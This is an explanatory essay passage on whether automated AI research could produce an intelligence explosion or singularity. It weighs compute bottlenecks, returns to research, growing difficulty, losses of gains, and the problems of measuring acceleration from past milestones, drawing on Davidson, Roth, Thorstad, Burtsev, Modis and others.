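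Better algorithms may also allow more experiments, so that input need not stay fixed. If ρ is −1 and only labour grows a hundredfold, research becomes 1.98 times as fast. If the number of experiments also grows tenfold, research becomes 18 times as fast. Whitfill concluded that an explosion can occur even when AI labour and experiments are complements, if research improves both quickly enough.

This conclusion depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, every gain in efficiency lets them run more. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, better algorithms make both more efficient, and a company can run no more experiments per large training run than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that if experiments must grow this way, the limited data rule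 out an explosion from software alone, but that nobody knows whether they must. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive.

### Davidson's reasons for doubting the limit

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out what different values of ρ would mean for AI research with a fixed supply of chips. The table gives his ceilings on the speed of research, assuming equal weights. The last column adds the shortest possible time for an advance that takes two years at the present rate and always needs the same amount of research.

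| ρ | σ | Maximum speed of research | Floor on the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1 year |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 6 months |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times | 4 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 23 days |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times | 17 hours |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed out that a study of American factories found a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that, at that value, an explosion in AI software would end before efficiency improved tenfold. According to Davidson, economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI research to between about 2 and 100 times its present speed.

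He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion could multiply it many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one.

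Davidson's most direct objection is that any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up is implausible. With ρ at −0.4, trillions of researchers with the greatest possible intelligence could make progress only six times as fast. Davidson thinks they could do better by running smaller experiments and improving every part of the software. His judgement rests partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling.

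Labour and capital also seem to replace each other more easily over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets many new workers may not have enough machines for them, but its owners can later reorganise production around the larger workforce. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In principle, they could calculate the results of an experiment in their heads. He accepts that this would be impractical, and it would still require computing power because AI researchers need chips to think.

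Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Over the previous decade, the world became able to run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs, but he says that algorithms did not improve more slowly as a result. This is good evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size matter. They may still limit progress, though, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for part of the shortage.

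AI can improve in several ways, and a company needs only one that works. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, build better scaffolds or use AI to produce better training data. If these methods could raise progress to at most 3, 10 and 50 times its present speed, the overall limit would be 50 times. Having several methods therefore raises the limit, but removes it only if at least one method has no limit.

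Some routes to further progress may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", temporary accelerations when AI improves one part of a system much faster than the rest. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power, cutting one's use to almost nothing can at most double overall efficiency. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency by using the chip more fully.

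Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of chips would have little effect until late in an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in computing power for training within a year. His reasons mostly weaken the claim that the ceiling on progress is low. A ceiling still exists if chips are scarce and ρ is even slightly negative, but it may be too high to prevent very rapid change.

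### A choice among projects

The CES function treats research as a single activity to which every input contributes. In practice, researchers can choose what to work on, and a step that one project requires may be irrelevant to another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, built a computer model in which this choice plays a large part. He describes it in *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*.

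Each research project in the model is a list of tasks of various types. When a civilisation completes a project, it can do some new types of task and do some old ones faster. Harder projects need exponentially more tasks and more types of task. The program chooses the projects, tasks and gains at random. The user can put some types of task "off limits", either permanently, so that no project ever makes them faster, or until technology reaches a certain level.

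Kokotajlo expected progress to take off only when nearly every type of task could be improved, as Amdahl's law would suggest. At first the results seemed to fit this. But in later runs, growth still accelerated when a substantial fraction of task types could not be improved. The number of completed projects usually grew exponentially or faster, and sometimes the curve became almost vertical. This often happened even when he kept research effort constant, for instance by allowing work on only 100 projects at a time.

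He was unsure how to explain this, but choosing among projects can produce it. Suppose a fifth of all task types are off limits and each project needs a random selection of types. A project that needs 5 types has a 33 per cent chance of avoiding all those that are off limits. The chance falls to 11 per cent with 10 types and about 1 per cent with 20. Out of 10,000 projects that need 10 types each, about 1,070 would therefore need none that are off limits.

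Projects without closed work, which tools can't speed up, can keep getting faster. Suppose two projects both take three years at first, and only one includes closed work, which takes two of those years. Once tools make all other work a hundred times as fast, the project with closed work still takes just over two years, while the other takes 11 days. A civilisation that works on whatever it can finish soonest will complete many projects without closed work. Each may speed up others like it or make new ones possible, so progress accelerates even though the closed tasks never get faster.

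If at most 100 projects can overlap, overlap cannot explain the acceleration, because it divides the minimum time between completed projects by at most 100. Growth can keep accelerating only if some projects avoid most of the slow work.

The argument against a singularity therefore needs the premise that every set of projects that could keep speeding itself up includes a slow step, not just that most projects do. Closed tasks would be harder to avoid if later projects needed more types of task, as the harder ones do in Kokotajlo's model. A closed task that every project needed would also impose a floor, but such a task is unlikely if the lists are random. In reality, some requirements may be universal. For example, every AI software project has to run calculations on some kind of hardware.

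The simulation is weak evidence about how technology develops. Kokotajlo looked at only a handful of runs and did not compare the settings systematically. A nearly vertical curve in a program that runs for a limited time also doesn't prove that the model has a finite-time singularity. He worried that he had made mistaken assumptions without noticing, and that the results might depend on the probability distributions he had hastily chosen for generating projects. He never saw steady growth followed by stagnation, but he thought he might not have looked hard enough for settings that produce it.

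He also doubted whether each project should have only one list of tasks. People can often finish a project another way, for example by having a computer try every possibility instead of thinking of a clever solution. Adding such alternatives would make closed tasks easier to avoid, so in this respect the model may understate how often researchers can get around them.

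## Whether each advance speeds up the next by as much as the last

The argument's third premise is that every advance speeds up the improvable work by the same factor. In the example with a ten-year first interval, the improvable work takes eight years at first, then four, two and one. These figures assume that each advance needs as much work as the last. If later advances need more, the extra work offsets some or all of the speed-up.

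The table assumes that tools still double in speed with each advance.

| Work for each advance, compared with the last | Intervals with a two-year residue (years) | Intervals with no residue (years) | Total with no residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10, 6, 4, 3 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 years |
| 1.5 times | 10, 8, 6.5, 5.4 | 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 | 32 years |
| Twice | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | infinite |
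| Three times | 10, 14, 20, 29 | 8, 12, 18, 27 | infinite |

If each advance needs twice as much work as the last, the faster tools only offset the extra work, so the interval stays at ten years, far above the two-year floor. If each needs three times as much, the intervals get longer. Neither case produces a singularity, even if tools can speed up all the work. Growing difficulty is therefore a separate obstacle to a singularity, and its strength depends on how fast difficulty grows relative to how fast the tools improve.

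### Roth's toy model

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speed*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth asked what would happen if research had diminishing returns. He was responding to a popular illustration in which an AI takes nine days to make its first breakthrough and becomes about 10 per cent faster with each one. The intervals then shrink by a constant ratio, so infinitely many breakthroughs fit into about three months.

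In his model, research accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence, I. Intelligence depends on the total research so far, R, according to

I = R^a.

The exponent a measures the returns to research. Doubling intelligence takes twice as much research if a is 1, and four times as much if a is one half.

After n units of research, intelligence is n^a, so the next unit takes about 1/n^a times as long as the first. The times in the table are for a first unit that takes a year.

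| a | 100th unit | 10,000th unit | First million units | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 days | 3.7 days | about 2,000 years | infinite |
| 1 | 3.7 days | 53 minutes | 14.4 years | infinite |
| 1.5 | 9 hours | 32 seconds | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |

The time for each unit falls towards zero in all three rows, so none of them has a floor. But the times add up to a finite total only if a is above 1. If a is between 0 and 1, research keeps getting faster but never reaches a singularity.

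When a is between 0 and 1, intelligence grows as a power of time: linearly if a is one half, and with the square of time if a is two thirds. Roth also tried much harsher returns, with intelligence growing as the logarithm of research. It had not reached 17 after a million steps, and reaching 30 would take about 370 billion. When a is 1, growth is exponential, and after a thousand steps intelligence is a number with more than 300 digits. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires research with no diminishing returns, which seemed unlikely to him. He added in a postscript that intelligence in the model becomes infinite in finite time if a is above 1.

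The picture changes if an advance means a doubling of intelligence instead of a unit of research. Each doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a), and the system does that research twice as fast as before. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/a − 1)

times as long as the last. With a at one half, the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, even though each unit of research takes less time than the one before. The condition for a singularity is the same either way, because the doublings also have a finite total only if a is above 1.

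### Multiplicative gains and growing capital

Paul Christiano disputed Roth's view that a = 1 is an extreme case. In Roth's model with a = 1, every discovery adds the same amount to intelligence. Christiano thought that a clever trick more naturally, and more often in practice, raises efficiency by something like 10 per cent. If each discovery speeds up the search for the next by 10 per cent, infinitely many discoveries fit into eleven times the time taken to make the first. Roth accepted this, calling it "a simple point that I hadn't thought about".

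The claim that constant effort yields a constant percentage gain restates the third premise, so the disagreement is about evidence. Christiano's main example was semiconductors, where performance has grown much faster than research spending. In Roth's model, that means *a* is above 1. Christiano thought such returns were probably quite common.

He also pointed out that Roth's model keeps the number of machines fixed. In a standard growth model, output depends on both technology and capital, such as computers, and people can invest output in improving either. Suppose research and capital grow in proportion, and technology is research raised to the power 0.1, a very low return. Output is then proportional to capital raised to the power 1.1, so capital grows slightly faster than exponentially. If capital initially grows at 10 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 100 years.

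Later models develop the same idea. Davidson and colleagues find that automated research can offset diminishing returns because progress in one field helps others and higher output funds more research. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI performs 13 per cent of tasks. The threshold is this low because the model assumes tasks that only people can do never hold back output.

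Growing capital weakens the objection from diminishing returns, but it makes a minimum time for each advance more likely. People have to build the extra machines and extract the materials for them, and Christiano accepted that a singularity might therefore take years instead of weeks. If construction has any minimum time, the feedback loop through capital cannot produce a singularity, however good the returns are.

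### How Jones's equation applies to AI

Economists usually describe the growth of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the form that Cunningham and colleagues use, technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add, and β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of L^λ/A^β. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as technology improves. With both exponents at 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth rate unless the number of researchers also doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing steadily.

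For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of algorithms. Doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, plays the same role as Roth's a, with the same threshold of 1.

This ratio can be estimated before AI does any of the research. Under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 30 per cent a year while effort grows by 20 per cent, the ratio is about 1.5.

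### Estimates of returns to software research

Forethought's Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such AIs. If each doubling requires 50 per cent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and all of them fit into eight months. If the number of papers triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

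To see which case is more realistic, they collected estimates of returns for several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated returns |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

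Epoch's estimate for image recognition is its most relevant to leading AI systems, but the likely range is 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of researchers, and it covers the efficiency of training a system, while the paper-writing example is about the efficiency of running one. The last row is a much rougher estimate, which divides a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

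Eth and Davidson think these figures leave out some progress. Improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, and might as much as double the returns. New abilities, as opposed to old ones that now need less compute, might double the returns again. Their best guess for current returns is therefore between about 1 and 4.

They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for research on a fixed stock of chips. Chips limit how many experiments researchers can run. Past researchers could also look for easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and those would run out if the scale stopped growing.

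The lower range includes both slowing and accelerating progress. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With returns of 2, each takes about 71 per cent as long, so if the first takes a month, all the doublings, however many, fit into three and a half months. Even returns below 1 allow a burst of fast progress. At 0.7, if the first doubling takes 30 days, the next four would take roughly 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, giving about a thirtyfold improvement in under a year.

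None of these values creates a floor under the doubling times, which either lengthen or keep shrinking towards zero. The calculation also leaves out any minimum time for a round of research. Returns above 1 would therefore remove one obstacle to a singularity, but a residue could still prevent one. Eth and Davidson expect returns to fall eventually, reaching zero at the physical limit of what software can do on a given set of chips. They see no reason to think this limit lies just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research.

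### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One is that each advance is harder than the last. The others are that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, that bottlenecks slow growth, that physical resources run out, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The claim requires very fast growth over a long period, but not growth to infinity.

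He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are shrewder and swim deeper. In medicine, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it.

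Thorstad's other main example is Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so it took about eighteen times as much research to keep the same pace. That is about four doublings of research effort, while computing power doubled roughly 21 times. The returns were therefore about 5, close to Davidson's estimates of 5 to 7 for computer hardware. With returns of 5, if the technology did its own research, each doubling would take about 57 per cent as long as the last, ignoring construction time. Returns can therefore be far above the threshold even when ideas are becoming much harder to find.

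Thorstad says his reasons put the burden of proof on defenders of a singularity, not that they make one impossible, and he examines whether Chalmers has met that burden. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption that closely resembles a constant speed-up factor. His evidence is that Alan Turing's design abilities differed only slightly from an average person's, yet Turing helped to create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that one case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Many people may also have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

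This is a good objection to any claim that the factor stays constant forever. It also applies to measured returns, since returns of 1.4 today may not last through twenty more doublings.

Only one of Thorstad's five reasons, bottlenecks, could create a floor in the sense used here. Physical constraints, another of his reasons, could instead put a ceiling on capability.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered such criticisms in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments for it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also use evidence on machine learning and their own mathematical model to argue that even strong growth is plausible.

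By default, they assume that twice as much effective computing power gives twice as much research labour. When one reader objected that copies of the same AI would share its blind spots, Kirk-Giannini replied that if a company could duplicate a talented engineer, the copies could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept less talented people.

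The assumption matters because the estimated returns are close to 1. If twice the computing gave only 1.6 times as much research labour, effective returns would fall from 1.4 to 0.95, and each doubling would take slightly longer than the last.

### Losses and growing difficulty together

Losing a constant share of each gain cannot prevent a singularity if every advance needs the same amount of work, but it can if advances get harder. Burtsev's reproduction number R accounts for this loss. It is the feedback from the part of each gain that survives development, divided by the growth in difficulty. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 3 per cent and makes further progress 1 per cent harder. If half of the gain survives testing, training and release, R is 1.5 and the feedback amplifies itself. If only 30 per cent survives, R is 0.9 and the effect dies away.

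In the basic model, adding researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI research has crossed the threshold, and a system that has crossed it may at first accelerate no more than usual.

Burtsev illustrates the model with a fixed limit on capability, and progress gets harder as capability nears that limit. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit and superintelligence at 80 per cent of the way. He sets the starting rate so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys, and varies only the strength of the feedback.

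| Strength of feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a feedback strength of 0.5, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner than with none. In the three strongest cases, R rises above 1 for a while and then falls, because difficulty grows without bound near the limit. A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. The feedback strengths are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

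The threshold can also apply to several laboratories together. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Their combined R is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

Two things prevent a singularity in Burtsev's model. In its scenarios, an improvement raises research productivity only after half a year, so each generation takes at least that long. Growing difficulty also slows progress as capability nears the limit, though it sets no minimum generation time.

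### A comparison with current AI research

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how close AI research is to the threshold. They count acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues without more people, chips or other outside inputs. This condition is weaker than a singularity, because acceleration can be self-sustaining at one level of capability and stop at a higher one.

Their condition for acceleration to sustain itself is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability. They set the returns at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort put into improving them have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that doubling the efficiency of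 algorithms adds about 4.5 points. To meet the condition, each point must then raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

The best available estimate is that each additional point a model scores raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity, and the estimate spreads that increase over the 16 points, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, so they conclude that AI research is currently below the threshold, though the effect of each point appears to be growing.

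The conclusion depends on the estimate of returns. At 9 per cent a point, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort about 1.5-fold, less than the doubling required. But one cited estimate puts the growth in efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, returns would be about 2.1 and the required increase would fall to about 1.4-fold, so 9 per cent would be enough. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean lower returns.

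Even if acceleration sustains itself, AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where results can be tested quickly, without improving as much at other kinds of work. Falling below the threshold implies slower growth but no minimum time for each generation, because the calculation doesn't include one.

### When a growing share of each gain is lost

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects losses to increase as AI does more of the research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he accepts that AI is already improving itself but thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

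Lambert gives three sources of friction. First, AI agents are good at improving one measurable result, but building a leading model means balancing many, and a better test score may not make a model more useful. Second, people will continue to decide which projects get expensive computing power. Third, each extra agent adds less than the one before. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can direct thirty or forty well, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems that direct other agents to have the same problem, partly because similar models propose similar solutions.

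The outcome depends on how quickly the losses grow, which his argument doesn't specify. Suppose the first interval is ten years, all the work is improvable, and an advance would halve the next interval if none of its gain were lost. If the first advance passes on its full gain, the second a half, the third a third and so on, the interval falls to 1.3 years after ten advances and to about three weeks after a thousand. It continues towards zero, but too slowly for a singularity. If the fractions are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the interval never falls below about 3.2 years. Losses that grow this quickly set a minimum interval even though no step in the research has a minimum time.

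## How the conclusion depends on what is observed

People have to use records of past progress to estimate how fast such losses grow, how long the residue is and how large the improvable share is. To do this, they must decide which events count as advances, how to measure capability and which past conditions will last. A critic can therefore object that the floor comes from these choices rather than from technology itself. The objection takes four forms. Three count just as much against forecasts of a singularity, and the fourth counts against any forecast that extends a past trend.

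### Which events count as advances

A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* shows the time between major events in the history of life and technology shrinking from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil based one version of the chart on a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks a singularity cannot happen.

Modis (2012) explains in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that he gathered 302 events from about fifteen timelines, looked for dates around which they clustered, and turned the clusters into the list's 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He acknowledges the list's weaknesses. One timeline came without dates, which he supplied himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Each date is an average over a cluster, so the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears about ten million years too late.

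The table gives the last five milestones.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Half the time left until 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 284 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 126 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 65 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 40 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown | 17 |

The last column comes from a formula in Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. He found that the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left until 2029. Each wait is then about half of the time remaining, so the formula gives Solomonoff's halving series over ten billion years. It fits the whole list almost perfectly, but the dates span so many powers of ten that a wait could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the fit much.

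If the pattern had continued, further milestones would have arrived around 2012, 2020 and 2025. Korotayev doesn't expect it to continue to infinity. He thinks the pace of change will more probably begin to fall after 2029.

Modis used the same dates to forecast a slowdown. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumes all milestones are equally important. Halving the time until the next milestone therefore doubles the change. Nobody measured the change separately, so his curve of rising change contains no information beyond the dates.

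He then fitted two curves. On the exponential curve, each wait is slightly less than half as long as the last, so the waits add up to a finite total. The next five milestones come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. On the S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, the next milestones come in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The current wait of 38 years is the shortest, and later waits get longer instead of settling at a floor.

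In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) judges that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential curve has occurred. He accepts that there have been many smaller advances, but none comparable to the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Other people could judge this differently. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggests that the milestone of 2033 could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields. Someone who thought that AI had already achieved enough to count would date the same milestone about ten years earlier.

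Modis also considers whether the acceleration might be an illusion. An acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and he accepts that this alone could explain the whole pattern.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but an event ten times as old is a tenth as likely to get onto a list. The list will then contain as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. This is the pattern Korotayev found, except that the waits between events shrink to zero at the date when someone wrote the list instead of in 2029.

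The best evidence against an illusion is that a second list gives nearly the same result. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled it at almost the same time as Modis compiled his, from different sources, and neither knew of the other's work. Korotayev's method, applied to Panov's list, puts the singularity in 2027, so one man's choices are unlikely to have produced the pattern. But both men were looking back from the early 2000s, and fading memory could have affected both lists in the same way. Population figures don't have this problem, because demographers count people rather than select events. Von Foerster's hyperbola, which was fitted to population figures, gave nearly the same date before it failed.

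Small decisions about dates also affect the result. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) still uses the list, but puts modern physics and electricity 100 years before 2020, whereas Modis put them 100 years before 2000. Twenty years make no practical difference to the date of the first animals, but moving every date twenty years later would move the fitted singularity from 2029 to 2049. *The Singularity in Big History* notes that writers have variously seen a path to a singularity, an S-curve and no pattern in the long-run record, which is unsurprising given how much the result depends on such decisions.

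A stricter definition of an advance doesn't remove the difficulty. *Question 5*, a forum post about when human-level AI might arrive, defines a major breakthrough as a discovery that changes the basic approach of AI research, such as deep learning. It asks readers whether the waits between breakthroughs will get shorter, get longer or stay the same. A commenter replied with an example, "Zeno's breakthrough", in which discoveries come faster and faster while progress slows down.

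In the example, the first discovery comes after, say, one year and adds one unit of knowledge. The second comes half a year later and adds half a unit, the third comes a third of a year after that and adds a quarter, and the fourth comes a quarter of a year after that and adds an eighth. Discoveries come more and more often, but knowledge grows more slowly with each discovery after the second, and the total never reaches two units.

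Suppose a discovery must add at least a sixteenth of a unit to count as a breakthrough. The first five qualify, and a chart of them accelerates. The sixth adds only a thirty-second, so the chart suddenly stops. Someone could keep it accelerating by lowering the threshold to admit the sixth, and then again to admit the seventh. The post's author answered that such small steps would hardly count as breakthroughs under the definition. The commenter replied that if each discovery were 99 per cent as large as the last, people might lower the threshold without noticing. At that rate, the size of a discovery would take 69 steps to halve.

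The length of the floor depends on the bar for what counts as an advance. In the example where intervals fall from ten years towards two, someone who counts only every second advance will see intervals of 16, 7 and 4.75 years, falling towards four, so the floor doubles but doesn't disappear. If the bar moves over time, it can also hide a floor or make one appear where none exists. For example, if researchers report one advance from the first two-year cycle, two from the second and four from the third, the intervals between reported advances will halve with each cycle, although every cycle still takes two years.

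Fixing the rule in advance solves the second problem but leaves the first. Ord's generation time is a better answer to both, because nobody has to decide whether an improved system is important enough to count. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which a system practises on problems with checkable answers. People would still have to choose which feedback loop to measure, but they can do this by finding out which improvements contribute to which later ones.

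### How many intervals it takes to see a floor

Even with a perfect rule for counting advances, the early intervals are very little evidence of whether there is a floor. If the residue always takes two years, the intervals in the standard example are 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 years. If it always takes a fifth of the interval, so that there is no floor, they are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16 and 1.30 years. Suppose that any measurement of an interval can be wrong by up to 20 per cent of its true length.

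| Interval | Two-year floor | Possible measurements | No floor | Possible measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 8 to 12 | 10 | 8 to 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 4.8 to 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 to 7.2 |
| 3rd | 4 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 to 4.3 |
| 4th | 3 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 2.16 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 5th | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 1.30 | 1.0 to 1.6 |

The ranges overlap until the fifth interval. With luck, measuring the third or fourth could show whether there is a floor, but only measuring the fifth is certain to. If there is no floor, the fifth interval ends after 23 years, and infinitely many advances will follow within the next two years.

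Real observers would need more data, because they wouldn't know in advance which two series to compare. Suppose the true intervals have a floor and the first six are 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 years. An observer could explain all six with a series that starts at 8.4 years and shrinks by a quarter each time, to 6.3, 4.7, 3.5, 2.7 and 2.0. Every true interval is within 20 per cent of the corresponding number in this series, which has no floor and reaches a singularity about six years after the sixth interval. The seventh true interval is 2.13 years, and no series that shrinks by a constant ratio can match all seven that closely.

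Lower floors take longer to detect. If 99 per cent of the work is improvable and each advance halves the time it takes, the floor is about five weeks, but the intervals don't differ clearly from the halving series until the seventh. If there were no floor, the singularity would be eight weeks away when that interval ended. A floor becomes visible only when the intervals have fallen most of the way to it, so observers cannot get much warning of either a floor or a singularity from past intervals.

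Forecasters who extend rising curves have the same difficulty detecting a ceiling from early data. Modis compares an exponential curve with an S-curve that starts the same way. When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its final height, the exponential is only 11 per cent above it. An exponential fitted cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did. The two curves then separated, when the country had produced about a fifth of the final total the S-curve predicted.

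An early fit can also put the ceiling in the wrong place. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, and it levelled off at 1,750 billion people around the year 2700. He puts the possible error at up to 75 per cent either way. But his S-curve for the years since 1900 levels off far below the bottom of that range, although the two fits differ only in the choice of years and the spacing of the data.

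Ord reaches a similar conclusion about AI. Whether growth leads to a singularity depends on how the process behaves over its whole course, and faster growth at one stage can make up for slower growth at another. Measurements over a limited period therefore can't confirm or rule out an explosion unless one already knows the form of the equation. Returns to research above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are some evidence against it. But Ord also recommends checking whether the returns are rising or falling, and how far the generation time could still shrink. In Burtsev's model, the feedback can cross its threshold before anyone sees an acceleration.

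Someone who believes in a floor can best reply by timing the slow work itself rather than whole intervals. In the second interval of the example, which lasts six years in both series, the slow work takes two years if there is a floor and 1.2 years if there isn't. Measurements accurate to within 20 per cent would give between 1.6 and 2.4 years in the first case and between 0.96 and 1.44 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so two intervals are enough to tell the cases apart, instead of five.

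This test requires records of how long each step took, which historians of technology rarely have but a company can keep. It also shows only that the slow work has not become faster so far. If a step took two years in each of the first two intervals, somebody could still find a replacement that takes one year in the third.

### Which scale measures capability

There is no agreed scale for the capability of AI systems, and the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. On that measure, the strength of the same programs has grown exponentially, so it makes little sense to ask whether their progress is really linear or exponential.

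Taking logarithms, however, cannot create or remove a singularity, because a number that grows without limit has a logarithm that also grows without limit. Suppose one quantity doubles every two years and another follows Solomonoff's halving series. On a logarithmic scale where each doubling is one step, the first quantity rises one step every two years, which is linear growth. The second reaches its first step after 2 years, its second after 3 and its third after 3.5, and it passes every finite level before year 4.

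Ord calls two measures *similar* if unlimited growth in either one implies unlimited growth in the other. People who use similar measures may disagree about whether growth is exponential, but they will agree about whether there is a singularity.

Two measures of the same machine can differ in whether they have a singularity. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, but it can also be measured by the share of tasks the machine gets right. A machine that fails once in every 10 tasks has a success rate of 90 per cent. One failure in 100 tasks means 99 per cent, and one in 1,000 means 99.9 per cent. If the machine stops failing altogether, the time between failures becomes infinite, which is a singularity, while the success rate only reaches 100 per cent.

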